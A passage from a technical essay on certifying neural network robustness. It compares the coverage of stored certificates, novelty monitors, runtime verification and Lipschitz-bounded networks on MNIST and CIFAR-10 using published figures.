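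Other methods give much higher estimates of $k$. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Close to the surface, the model's corrections point almost straight back towards it. The number of independent directions among these corrections is $d - k$, which gives $k$. The estimates for MNIST digits ranged from 66 for the 1s to 152 for the 9s.

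| Estimate | $k$ | Increase in data to halve the distance to the nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Pope and colleagues | 7–13 | 128 to 8,192 times |
| MNIST, *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* | 15 | about 33,000 times |
| MNIST digits, Stanczuk and colleagues | 66–152 | at least $7 \times 10^{19}$ times |
| CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues | 13–26 | 8,192 to 67 million times |
| CIFAR-10, *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* | 35 | 34 billion times |
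| ImageNet, Pope and colleagues | 26–43 | 67 million to 9 trillion times |

The lowest estimates are probably too low. When Stanczuk and colleagues created images with exactly 100 dimensions, the neighbour-based method that Pope's group used gave estimates of 34 to 40, while Stanczuk's method gave 98 to 100. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026), Huang, Chen and Chung also report that distance-based methods tend to underestimate dimension. They corrected for this by comparing the data with simulated samples of known dimension. Their estimates were 14 to 20 for two MNIST digits and, depending on the variant, 16 to 34 for CIFAR-10 birds and 22 to 59 for ImageNet butterflies.

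The case for values near 100 is less settled. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) gives 66 to 120 dimensions per MNIST digit, but it closely follows the same diffusion approach, so it adds little independent support. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* compares eight other methods on the digit 1, of which seven gave between 8 and 15 dimensions and one gave 85. That last method also gave 26 dimensions for the face pictures, which should have three, so it probably overestimates.

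Estimating how much data dense sampling needs may not require the true value of $k$. The rate at which neighbours have become closer so far is a reasonable guide to what a moderate amount of extra data would achieve, even if the rate slows later. With the lowest MNIST estimate of $k$, halving the distance between neighbours would take about 7.7 million digits, which is conceivable. With the estimate of 15, it would take about 2 billion. Certifying a ball around each of those would take a single machine 62 years at one second per certificate, and one halving might not be enough. For CIFAR-10, halving the distance would take from 410 million to more than $10^{15}$ photographs, depending on the estimate.

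The objection therefore holds for systems with few inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, and if each is scaled to run from 0 to 1, 3,125 boxes of radius 0.1 would fill the input space. The objection might also hold for the simplest images, but it fails for photographs under almost all of the published estimates.

Noise makes it even harder for very small balls to cover new inputs. Pope and colleagues deliberately increased the dimension of image datasets by adding random noise with many independent components, and a camera's sensor adds similar noise to every photograph. With a radius of 1/255, a second photograph of exactly the same scene falls outside the ball if sensor noise shifts even one colour value by two steps.

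## What passing a novelty check does and does not show

A new photograph usually falls outside every ball that developers have certified, but a novelty check will probably accept it. It is tempting to treat that acceptance as a substitute for a certificate, by reasoning like this:

1. The novelty check accepted this input.
2. Inputs that the check accepts resemble the training data.
3. The developers certified the network on such data.
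4. Therefore a proof covers this input.

The system's log shows that the check accepted the input, and if the check is good, accepted inputs do resemble the training data. The mistake is in the phrase "such data", which could mean two things. Developers certify balls around particular points drawn from the same distribution as new inputs. If "such data" means those points and their balls, the premise is true but doesn't cover a new input outside them. The conclusion would follow if the phrase meant everything the distribution can produce, but nobody has proved the premise in that sense.

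Let $A$ be the set of inputs that the check accepts and $C$ the certified set. Passing the check guarantees that an input is certified only if $A \subseteq C$. Developers build the check from the training data and obtain $C$ from a verifier, and neither step compares $A$ with $C$.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example of a classifier that takes a single number. Its training data are 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and 0.7 and 1.0 with label 1. After training, it switches from 0 to 1 at about 0.6946. The nearest training point, 0.7, is about 0.0054 from the switch, so a certificate of radius 0.005 is valid at all five points. Suppose a novelty check accepts any number from 0 to 1. It accepts 0.55, where the classifier is stable but no certified interval applies. It also accepts 0.692, where an interval of the same radius would include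 the switch, so no verifier could certify that interval.

Perfect results at sampled points do not extend to all the points between them. Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that robustness certification is futile, because every classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary, and no point on the boundary is robust. That conclusion is too strong, because the certificate at 0.7 remains true whatever happens at 0.692, and because their argument considers every possible input, whereas a real data source may rarely produce inputs near the boundary.

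### How two monitors decide

Many novelty checks examine the network's hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output, and compare their values for a new input with those from training. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes two such designs, one based on which neurons are on and the other on the range of each neuron's values.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, build the on-off version after training. They run the training data through the network and look at one ReLU layer near the output. A neuron counts as 1 if its value is above zero and as 0 otherwise, so each image produces a string of bits. For each class, the monitor stores the strings of all training images that the network classified correctly. It then adds every string that differs from a stored one in at most a chosen number of positions (the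 Hamming distance). At distance 1, for example, a stored 001 also admits 101, 011 and 000. When a new image arrives, the network predicts a class, and the monitor raises an alarm if the image's string is not in the set for that class.

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) builds a monitor from the neurons' actual values. For each class, it groups training inputs with similar values into clusters and draws the smallest box around each cluster. The monitor accepts a new input if its values lie in one of the boxes for the predicted class. In the paper's two-neuron example, the training inputs of one class gave values from 0 to 0.04 for one neuron and 0.27 to 0.39 for the other. A new input with values 0.04 and 0.39 would pass, although no training input produced both at once.

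These monitors offer guarantees only about their alarms. If the on-off monitor raises an alarm, the new string is further than the chosen distance from every stored string. Henzinger and colleagues prove that their monitor never rejects an input used to build it. They also prove that once further examples of the known classes no longer enlarge the boxes, a rejected input cannot belong to the predicted class. They give no matching guarantee for accepted inputs, and point out that an input from outside a class can still produce values inside that class's boxes.

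*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) adds a proof about the monitor. The method calculates worst-case bounds on the neurons' values when an input changes slightly, and builds the monitor from those bounds so that small disturbances cause fewer false alarms. It does not prove that the network's answer stays the same. An accepted input would have such a proof only if someone had verified the network for every input that meets the monitor's condition.

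Cheng and colleagues' monitor accepted 92.3% of new MNIST digits at Hamming distance 0 and 99.4% at distance 2, even though balls of radius 0.05 around the training images would contain none of the new digits.

### How many errors the monitors catch

A novelty check's acceptance of an input might still be evidence that the network classifies it correctly. The MNIST network that Cheng and colleagues monitored misread 1.19% of new digits, or 119 in every 10,000. Their published rates imply the following counts per 10,000 digits.

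| Hamming distance allowed | Alarms | Errors among the alarms | Errors accepted | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 37 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 75 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 100 | 16% |

At distance 0, acceptance is informative because the error rate among accepted digits is 0.4%, a third of the overall rate. At distance 2, the error rate is 1.0%, hardly better than with no monitor. Cheng and colleagues point out that the monitor then raises no warning for 99.4% of digits. But because it warns so rarely, it misses five out of six errors.

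In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) distinguish between detecting inputs from a foreign source and detecting inputs that the network gets wrong. A perfect novelty check accepts every familiar input, so it catches none of the network's errors on familiar inputs. When they simulated such a check in 18 tests that mixed familiar images with images of unknown classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93%.

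Even that figure makes the check look better than it is, because the network is bound to misclassify every image of an unknown class, and the perfect check flags them all. One of their CIFAR-10 networks classifies 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly. On a mix of 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 from unknown classes, it makes 10,630 errors. The perfect check catches 10,000 of them, or 94%, and misses all 630 errors on ordinary images.

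Guérin and colleagues also tested a real box monitor in 54 scenarios, including altered images, attacks and unknown classes. It caught 75% of errors on average, or 77% when the boxes were built without misclassified training images. About a third of the alarms were false in both versions. These averages again combine familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) report errors on familiar inputs separately in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*. Their monitors fit a bell curve to each neuron's training values and check how many neurons fall within the usual range. The researchers set the thresholds so that 10% of correctly classified inputs raised an alarm. A monitor that raised alarms at random at that rate would also catch about 10% of the errors.

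| Monitor | Errors caught on CIFAR-10 | Errors caught on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curves fitted within three clusters | 22% | 50% |
| Bell curves without clusters | 5% | 22% |
| Earlier version, using a different layer | 11% | 41% |

Another variant, which models the neurons jointly, caught 24% of the network's errors on CIFAR-10. The monitors are therefore somewhat useful for traffic signs, but on photographs even the best one accepted about three quarters of the network's errors, and one did worse than chance. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on camera-based aircraft landing, still treats novelty detection as at best a rough proxy for finding errors.

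Better error detection would not close the certification gap either. The ten MNIST networks that Le and Cao tested classified roughly 45 of every 100 digits correctly but without a certificate, and a perfect error detector would accept all of those digits.

### Certified accuracy as evidence about new inputs

Supporters of certification have a much better argument, which does not require the new input to lie in an existing ball. If developers can certify balls around 90% of a sample they did not use for training, the next input from the same source has about a 90% chance of having a certifiable ball of its own. This argument is sound for the same reason that test accuracy predicts accuracy in use.

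The certified rate is only a lower bound on the share of robust inputs. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) adds an upper bound. If an attack changes the prediction for 30% of inputs, at most 70% can be robust.

The sample size determines how precise the estimate is. Le and Cao tested each network on 100 digits with an L-infinity radius of 0.007. Consider a network for which the verifier succeeded on 54 of them, close to the average. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion $\hat p$ from $n$ trials, is

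$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 0.54$ and $n = 100$ this gives $0.539 \pm 0.096$, or 44% to 63%. Using all 10,000 test digits would narrow the interval to about one percentage point either side. But at the limit of five minutes per proof that Le and Cao set, that could take one machine up to 35 days.

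The interval is valid only if the sampled inputs are drawn independently from the source that will supply future inputs and that source does not change. Le and Cao used the first 100 images in the test set, which are not a random sample.

A novelty check can help monitor the second condition. If it normally flags 5% of inputs and starts to flag 15%, the source has probably changed and the old certified rate may no longer apply. Cheng and colleagues suggest using frequent alarms in this way. A steady alarm rate is weaker evidence that the source has not changed. If a post office starts to receive more 8s and fewer 1s, every digit may still look familiar, so the alarm rate may hold steady while the share of digits with provable balls falls.

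Passing the check is very weak evidence that an input has a provable ball. Suppose 54% of inputs have one and the check accepts 95% of inputs. If every flagged input has a provable ball, the rate among accepted inputs is $(0.54 - 0.05)/0.95$, or 51.6%. If no flagged input has one, the rate is $0.54/0.95$, or 56.8%. So passing can raise an input's chance of having a provable ball by less than three percentage points, whichever inputs the check flags.

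Certified accuracy supports a claim about an average, such as "about 54 of the next 100 digits will have a provable ball", but doesn't identify which 54. Proving a ball for a particular new input requires running the verifier on that input.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, distinguish pointwise guarantees, which hold for each certified input, from marginal ones, which limit how often approvals are wrong across many inputs. They replace a certificate that takes a lot of compute with a score that takes little, and approve inputs that score above a threshold. To set the threshold, they count the failures $k$ among $n$ calibration inputs and require $(k+1)/(n+1)$ to stay below a limit. The extra 1 accounts for the input not yet seen. They set the limit below the error rate they will tolerate, to allow for an attacker's changes.

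Unlike the usual threshold in a novelty check, this threshold controls false approvals, which matter more than false alarms to someone relying on robustness. The guarantee requires the calibration inputs and the unaltered new input to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the guarantee does not hold for any particular input, class or group.

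In their ImageNet experiment, the tolerated rate of false approvals was 5% of all images. The low-compute test approved 56% of images, so up to about 9% of those approvals could be false. The compute-heavy method it replaced, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. It certified 70% of images, but certified accuracy was only 56%, so about a fifth of its certified predictions were stable but wrong. For comparison, Zargarbashi and colleagues quote a certified accuracy of 35% for a verification method that needs no noisy copies, on a slightly different network.

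### Differences between training runs

A certified rate for one trained network may not apply to another trained in the same way. Le and Cao trained their ten MNIST networks with the same design and data, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but their certified rates varied widely.

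| Radius | Average share certified | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

Le and Cao report a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks. The choice of radius explains part of this gap. The average certified rate falls by about 59 points as the radius increases from 0.006 to 0.008, so networks whose robust balls differ only slightly in size can have very different certified rates. In a second experiment, networks that detected frost in images of Mars varied less, with standard deviations of 5 to 12 points.

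Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that reported improvements in certified robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. Some of those gains could be due to lucky seeds. However, the ten MNIST networks were not trained for robustness, and networks trained with methods designed for it may vary less between seeds.

To test whether a random seed that gives good results on some inputs also does so on others, Le and Cao split the 100 test inputs in half and compared each network's results on the two halves. For MNIST, the correlation was at least 0.966, which supports the statistical argument because a network that did well on one set of digits also did well on the other. For the Mars images, the correlation was as low as 0.31, which Le and Cao take as a warning that certified robustness may not carry over to new data.

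The Mars result is weaker evidence than it looks. With 50 images in each half, a network's rate could have a sampling error of about 7 points, while the standard deviation between networks was about 6 points at the radius with the lowest correlation. A low correlation is unsurprising when networks are about equally robust, and their average rate may still carry over well. Either way, developers need to measure the rate on the exact network they deploy, and again whenever they retrain it.

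### Weighting robustness by expected use

An average over a test set is misleading if the test set's mix of inputs differs from the mix users send, which engineers call the operational profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's tasks resemble the easier test and the rest resemble the harder one, the weighted average is 84%. If the proportions are reversed, it is 62%.

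Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine the operational profile with tests of robustness. They divide the input space into $m$ small cells, and estimate the chance $\mathrm{Op}_i$ that the next input falls in cell $i$ and the network's error rate $\lambda_i$ within that cell. The overall chance of a misclassification is then

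$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\, \lambda_i.$$

Their main example uses points in a unit square. The closest training points with different labels are about 0.008 apart, so they make each cell 0.004 wide and assume that all points in a cell share one true label. This gives 62,500 cells (250 × 250). They estimate $\mathrm{Op}_i$ by smoothing the density of the available data, and $\lambda_i$ by classifying random points in the cell and counting the wrong answers.

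To count wrong answers, Zhao and colleagues need a true label for each cell. If the cell contains labelled data, they use that label. If its data have conflicting labels, they set its error rate to 1, the worst case. If it contains no data, they classify random points in the cell and treat the network's majority answer as the true label. This last step is the weakest part of the model, because if the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the majority answer is also wrong and the estimated error rate is zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the majority answer is a strong assumption where a network performs very badly in some region.

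In the unit square, the estimated chance of error was 0.49%, but the network misclassified 1.8% of the test data. If the test data represent expected use, as the dataset is assumed to, both figures estimate the same quantity. The voting rule and the smoothing may each explain some of the difference. The stated upper bound of 0.4899% also looks too low. It matches the published formula only if the figure listed as a variance is a standard deviation. If that figure is a variance, the bound is about 0.9%.

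For images there are far too many cells to examine, so the original study used a network that compresses each image into a few numbers, 8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and examined only the most heavily used cells in that smaller space. The estimated chance of error was 3.7% for MNIST and 23% for CIFAR-10, compared with test errors of 2.4% and 8.5%. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extend the model in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They instead draw a random sample of regions and weight the results by expected use. They expect most empty cells to stay empty forever, because few small cells correspond to physically plausible images.

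Zhao and colleagues also suggest the cautious rule of assuming that the network is always wrong in cells that nobody has examined. Suppose the examined cells account for 99% of expected use and have an error rate of 0.5%. The overall estimate is $0.99 \times 0.005 + 0.01$, or about 1.5%, and two thirds of it comes from the unexamined cells. Unlike the vote, this rule cannot lead to an underestimate of errors in the unexamined cells, provided that the estimates of expected use are right.

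Developers can use certificates in the model in a similar way. If a verifier has proved that the network answers correctly in part of a cell, they can count the rest of the cell as errors. In two dimensions, a proved square half as wide as the cell covers a quarter of it, so the assumed error rate is 75%. In the 784 dimensions of MNIST, a proved region of the same relative width covers only $2^{-784}$ of the cell, so the assumed error rate is practically 100%.

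Estimates of expected use also have gaps. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses teams of language models, gives each category of input a range of probabilities rather than a single value. In the standard version of this method, a category with $m_k$ of $M$ logged uses has a probability between $m_k/(M+s)$ and $(m_k+s)/(M+s)$, where $s$ sets how cautious the range is. With $s = 2$, a category that never appears in 20 uses could still make up as much as 9% of future inputs, and after 2,000 uses that limit falls to 0.1%. Missing detail in the records is harder to allow for. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) shows that reliability claims based on coarse driving data can be too optimistic even when the data are used in a way meant to be conservative.

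## Certifying each input as it arrives

Stored certificates miss new inputs because their balls surround old ones. Developers can avoid this by running the verifier while the system is in use, on a ball around each input as it arrives. The input always lies inside that ball, so it is covered whenever the verifier can prove that the prediction is constant there.

Certifying each input as it arrives can cover far more inputs than certifying only the training points. Izza and Marques-Silva's classifier reads a number from 0 to 1 and switches label at about 0.6946. Certificates of radius 0.005 around its five training points cover 4% of the interval. A test of the same radius around each arriving number succeeds whenever the number is more than 0.005 from the switch, which covers 99% of the interval. No sound verifier can certify the other 1% at this radius, because the label changes within that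 distance.

With a real network, the verifier also fails on some inputs that are stable. The coverage gap becomes a refusal rate, the share of inputs that the system can't certify and must handle another way, such as by passing them to a fallback. Developers can estimate this rate in advance from the certified rate on a test set. Le and Cao's ten networks for recognizing digits had an average certified rate of 54% at radius 0.007, so they would refuse nearly half of all digits on average.

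### What a successful check proves

Let $x$ be the input the system should have received and $\tilde{x}$ the one it did receive, after sensor noise or tampering. Suppose a verifier proves that the prediction $f$ is constant within $\varepsilon$ of $\tilde{x}$. If the disturbance was no larger than $\varepsilon$, then $x$ is also within that distance, so $f(x) = f(\tilde{x})$. The operator needs to know only a limit on the size of the disturbance, not $x$ itself. If an attacker can exceed that limit, the altered input may have a valid certificate for the wrong label.

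Both predictions can still be wrong, as with any robustness certificate. Any connection between having a robust ball and being correct has to be shown with data.

### The robustness radius as a warning of errors

In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) propose rejecting inputs that have a small robustness radius, which is the radius of the largest ball around an input in which the prediction is constant. Inputs that the network gets wrong often have a small radius, as do images that an attacker has altered as little as possible.

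A verifier only checks whether a ball of a given radius is robust, so Liu and colleagues find the largest robust radius by bisection. They start with the range from 0 to 0.256, test the midpoint, keep the half that must contain the answer, and repeat until the range is narrower than 0.001. This takes about nine queries. Once the network is in use, a single query at a fixed threshold is enough.

The experiments used 31 networks trained on MNIST and three trained on CIFAR-10. In all 34, correctly classified inputs had a larger average radius than misclassified ones. The table gives three examples, with distances measured in L-infinity. The last column is for images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.

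| Network | Accuracy | Radius, correct | Radius, misclassified | Radius, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three layers of 30 neurons | 95.8% | 0.0227 | 0.0056 | 0.0020 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.6% | 0.0175 | 0.0064 | 0.0021 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 73.7% | 0.0017 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 |

These averages cover only ten inputs per category. They also come from an incomplete verifier, so the true radii may be larger. On the smallest network, where a complete verifier could compute the exact radii, the incomplete verifier's radii were between 44% and 100% of the exact values, except for a few inputs where it proved nothing.

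For the convolutional MNIST network, Liu and colleagues measured how many inputs each threshold rejects. The ranges below are from two samples of 100 inputs per category.

| Threshold | Correct inputs rejected | Misclassified inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0% | 48–49% |
| 0.010 | 3–4% | 75–80% |
| 0.012 | 7–8% | 89–90% |
| 0.016 | 24–28% | 100% |

This network misclassifies 138 of every 10,000 digits. A threshold of 0.010 would catch about 104 to 110 of those errors and reject roughly 300 to 400 correctly classified digits, so about a quarter of the rejected digits would be misclassified. The strictest version of Cheng and colleagues' activation monitor caught 69% of its network's errors and raised 766 alarms per 10,000 digits. The radius test seems to catch a larger share of errors with fewer alarms, although the networks differ and the samples are small.

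The 20–25% of misclassified digits that pass at 0.010 are wrong readings with valid certificates of that radius.

The test works poorly on CIFAR-10. Images altered by an attack that takes one large step had the same average radius as correctly classified images, 0.0017. Liu and colleagues blame the network's low accuracy. An attacker who knows about the threshold can also aim for a larger radius. On the convolutional MNIST network, doubling the attack's step size raised the average radius from 0.0032 to 0.0055, although the 0.010 threshold still caught at least 95% of those attacks.

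### Running times and deadlines

Liu and colleagues' complete verifier took 11 seconds per query on average for a network of only 100 neurons. Their incomplete verifier took between 0.07 and 2.7 seconds, depending on the network. A satellite controller discussed later in this section acts every 0.1 seconds, and only one of the 34 networks was small enough to be verified that quickly. These times come from a desktop computer without a graphics processor, so newer hardware and software would be faster.

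Current verifiers handle much larger networks but still fail to finish on some inputs. Ladner and colleagues describe a trial of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 contest, on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. It had up to 1,000 seconds to decide local robustness for each of 10,000 test images per network. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (5%) were unfinished at the limit. For the most accurate network, 14% were unfinished. Since the trial used whole test sets, it is a better guide to new inputs than the contest's selected problems. A controller that makes a decision every 0.1 seconds would have to make 10,000 decisions before an unfinished query reached its limit.

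Most of the contest's own time limits are shorter, but still much longer than a control deadline. In the table, a query counts as settled if the best verifier either proved the property or found a counterexample.

| Contest problems | Average time limit per query | Settled by the best verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers with 128 hidden neurons | 20 s | 100% |
| Image classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons | 30 s | 84% |
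| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 100 s | 80% |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 100 s | 89% |

Many queries finish well before the limit. The verifiers also take 0.9 to 10.9 seconds to start, but a system that kept one running would have to wait for this only once.

Complete verification therefore suits work that can wait several minutes, such as checking a batch of medical scans overnight. A system with a tight deadline can stop the verifier when time runs out and refuse the input. This is sound, but shortening the time limit can only increase the number of refusals.

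### Networks with a known Lipschitz bound

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, avoid the search for a proof by limiting how quickly the network's scores can change. A number $K$ is a Lipschitz bound for a function $g$ if

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le K\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

They measure straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences, so their radii are not directly comparable with the L-infinity radii above.

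Let $y_j$ be the highest score for an input, $y_i$ the score of another label, and $K_j$ and $K_i$ Lipschitz bounds for the two scores. If the input moves by at most $\varepsilon$, the highest score falls by at most $K_j\varepsilon$ and the other rises by at most $K_i\varepsilon$. Label $i$ therefore cannot overtake label $j$ if

$$y_j - y_i > (K_i + K_j)\,\varepsilon.$$

The network gets one extra output, which stands for refusal and has the score

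$$y_\bot = \max_{i \ne j}\,\{\,y_i + (K_i + K_j)\,\varepsilon\,\}.$$

If $y_j$ is greater than $y_\bot$, no other label can score higher than $j$ within the ball, so the system returns $j$ with a certificate. Otherwise it refuses.

A tighter version bounds the margin $y_j - y_i$ directly instead of adding two separate bounds. Suppose the margin over the runner-up is 1.2 and the margin over every other label has a Lipschitz bound of 3. No margin can reach zero until the input has moved by at least $1.2/3 = 0.4$. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the margin can shrink by at most 0.9, so the input passes. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the bound allows it to shrink by 1.5, so the system refuses the input. All inputs within that distance may still get the same label, because the true rate of change may be well below 3.

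Leino and colleagues calculate a bound for the whole network by multiplying the bounds of its layers. Each layer's bound is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU layer counts as 1. Two layers with norms of 1.5 and 2 give a bound of 3. The network's bound holds for every possible input, so developers calculate it once after training. Certifying an input then takes little more computation than an ordinary prediction. Leino and colleagues certified the CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images in 0.4 seconds, while randomized smoothing took about ten hours.

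The rule is useless for a network trained in the standard way. Leino and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network had a bound of more than 10 million, so a margin of 1.2 would certify a radius of roughly one ten-millionth. They therefore include the refusal output during training and treat refusal as a label that is never correct. This penalises steep scores, because they cause refusals, and it lowered the CIFAR-10 bound to 15.8.

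One objection to using a single bound for the whole input space is that it reflects the steepest slope anywhere, while a certificate depends only on the slope near one input. In response, Leino and colleagues prove that if local bounds can certify a classifier at a finite set of points, another classifier exists that gives those points the same labels and can be certified at all of them with a single global bound. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find this second classifier.

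The rule also makes accepted predictions consistent with one another. Suppose the system accepts an input only if it can certify a radius of $\varepsilon/2$. If two accepted inputs are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, the point halfway between them lies in both balls, so both inputs have the same label as that point. Accepted inputs with different labels are therefore more than $\varepsilon$ apart, and the system refuses a band of inputs between them.

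### Refusal rates and recent accuracy

Accuracy and certified accuracy together bound the refusal rate. The system refuses every correct prediction that it cannot certify. The refusal rate is lowest if it refuses nothing else, and highest if it also refuses every wrong prediction.

| Dataset and straight-line radius | Accuracy without refusals | Correct and certified | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
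| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% | 3.3–4.3% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% | 34.2–37.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% | 18.6–41.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 36/255 | 35.5% | 22.4% | 13.1–77.6% |

Certifying each input on arrival is a practical answer to the coverage gap for digits and a small radius, since the system certifies at least 95.7% of new digits. Photographs are harder to certify. On CIFAR-10, the network is almost nine percentage points less accurate than with standard training, and the system still rejects at least 18.6% of images. If it accepts every wrong prediction, 28% of the predictions it accepts are wrong.

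The CIFAR-10 radius is also small compared with camera noise. Changing each of a photograph's 3,072 colour values by one step out of 255 moves it a straight-line distance of $\sqrt{3072}/255$, or about 0.22. The certified radius is 0.14, so the certificate cannot rule out that such noise changed the prediction.

Certified accuracy has improved slowly since then. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends Lipschitz-bounded networks to billions of parameters and compares the results with earlier models. AOL, perhaps the best-known of those, certified 64.0% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 36/255, with an ordinary accuracy of 71.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, a 2025 model called BRONet certified 29.0%, with an ordinary accuracy of 41.2%. *LipNeXt* beats all of these figures, but AOL's 49.0% is still higher at the larger radius of 108/255 on CIFAR-10. Making the new networks larger increased their ordinary accuracy but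 lowered their certified accuracy, because they overfitted the small dataset.

More training data helps with overfitting. Brau and colleagues report that artificially generated images have added up to 8 percentage points to certified accuracy, and that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5. If each doubling kept adding 5 points, going from 64% to 90% would take about 37 times as much data, though they doubt that the gains can continue indefinitely. Halving the distance between neighbouring CIFAR-10 images would take far more data, an 8,192-fold increase by the most favourable estimate.

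### Proofs for every input above a confidence threshold

Developers can also do all the verification before deployment by proving that every input above some confidence threshold is stable. At runtime, the system only has to compare the network's confidence with that threshold. Unlike a novelty check, this comparison tests exactly the condition that the proof assumes.

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, measure confidence with softmax, a function that turns a network's scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The confidence is the largest of these numbers. For a threshold $\kappa$, they try to prove that

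$$\text{if } \|x - x'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \text{ and } \operatorname{conf}(x) > \kappa, \text{ then } f(x) = f(x')$$

for every pair of inputs. Their method joins two copies of the network, feeds $x$ to one and $x'$ to the other, and asks a verifier called Marabou for a pair that breaks the rule. The threshold is meant to exclude inputs near the boundary between labels, where no classifier can be stable.

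Marabou cannot handle softmax's curves, so Athavale and colleagues replace them with straight segments and allow for the error. With $n$ labels and an error of $\delta$ per segment, the allowance is

$$\frac{n-2}{(\sqrt{n-1}+1)^2} + 2\delta.$$

At their setting of $\delta = 0.005$, this is 0.01 for two labels, 0.34 for five and 0.51 for ten. The method also requires the approximate confidence to be above 0.5, so for a digit reader with ten labels, the true confidence would have to exceed 1.01, which is impossible. A sharper analysis could probably make the method work for ten labels, since the approximation improves as confidence approaches 1.

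Athavale and colleagues experimented on tables of personal data, using networks with up to 50 neurons. For a network that classifies credit risks, they found counterexamples at confidences below 0.7 and proved stability above 0.75. For three other networks, on income, reoffending and law school results, they proved stability at confidences above 0.5 in at most 50 seconds.

The income result is less impressive than it looks. The network only predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and with two labels its confidence is never below 0.5, so the proof covers practically every input. If the network's answer changed as a numerical input varied, there would be violations with confidence just above 0.5. The proof therefore suggests that the answer hardly depends on the numerical inputs. The network's accuracy of 77% is also close to what it would score by always predicting the lower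 income, which is correct for about three quarters of the people in the dataset.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, work with larger networks and images. They define confidence as the margin between the highest score and the next highest, which avoids softmax. For each pair of labels, a solver searches for the largest margin that a permitted change can overcome. Examples found by an attack give an initial lower bound on this margin, and the solver then tightens the bounds from above and below. If time runs out, the upper bound is still a valid threshold.

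Their networks have between 20 and 2,077 neurons. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could prove a global property only for networks with a few dozen neurons. The table gives the proved thresholds for L-infinity changes, averaged over pairs of labels. Both percentages are relative to the largest margin the network can produce for any input.

| Network | Change allowed per pixel | Proved threshold | Highest margin of any dataset image |
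|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons, trained against attacks | 0.05 | 58% | 73% |
| MNIST, 100 neurons, trained against attacks | 0.1 | 81% | 73% |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | 0.05 | 44% | 30% |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | 0.1 | 59% | 30% |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | 0.05 | 25% | 42% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 550 neurons | 0.05 | 59% | 46% |

In four of the six rows, the threshold is higher than the margin of the most confident image in the dataset, so on these averages the system would refuse every real image, although the proof holds for the whole input space. In the other two rows some images pass, but we can't tell how many from the highest margin alone. Some thresholds are also higher than necessary because the solver reached its three-hour limit. For the 550-neuron MNIST network and a change of 0.05, the lowest valid threshold could be anywhere from 23% to 44%.

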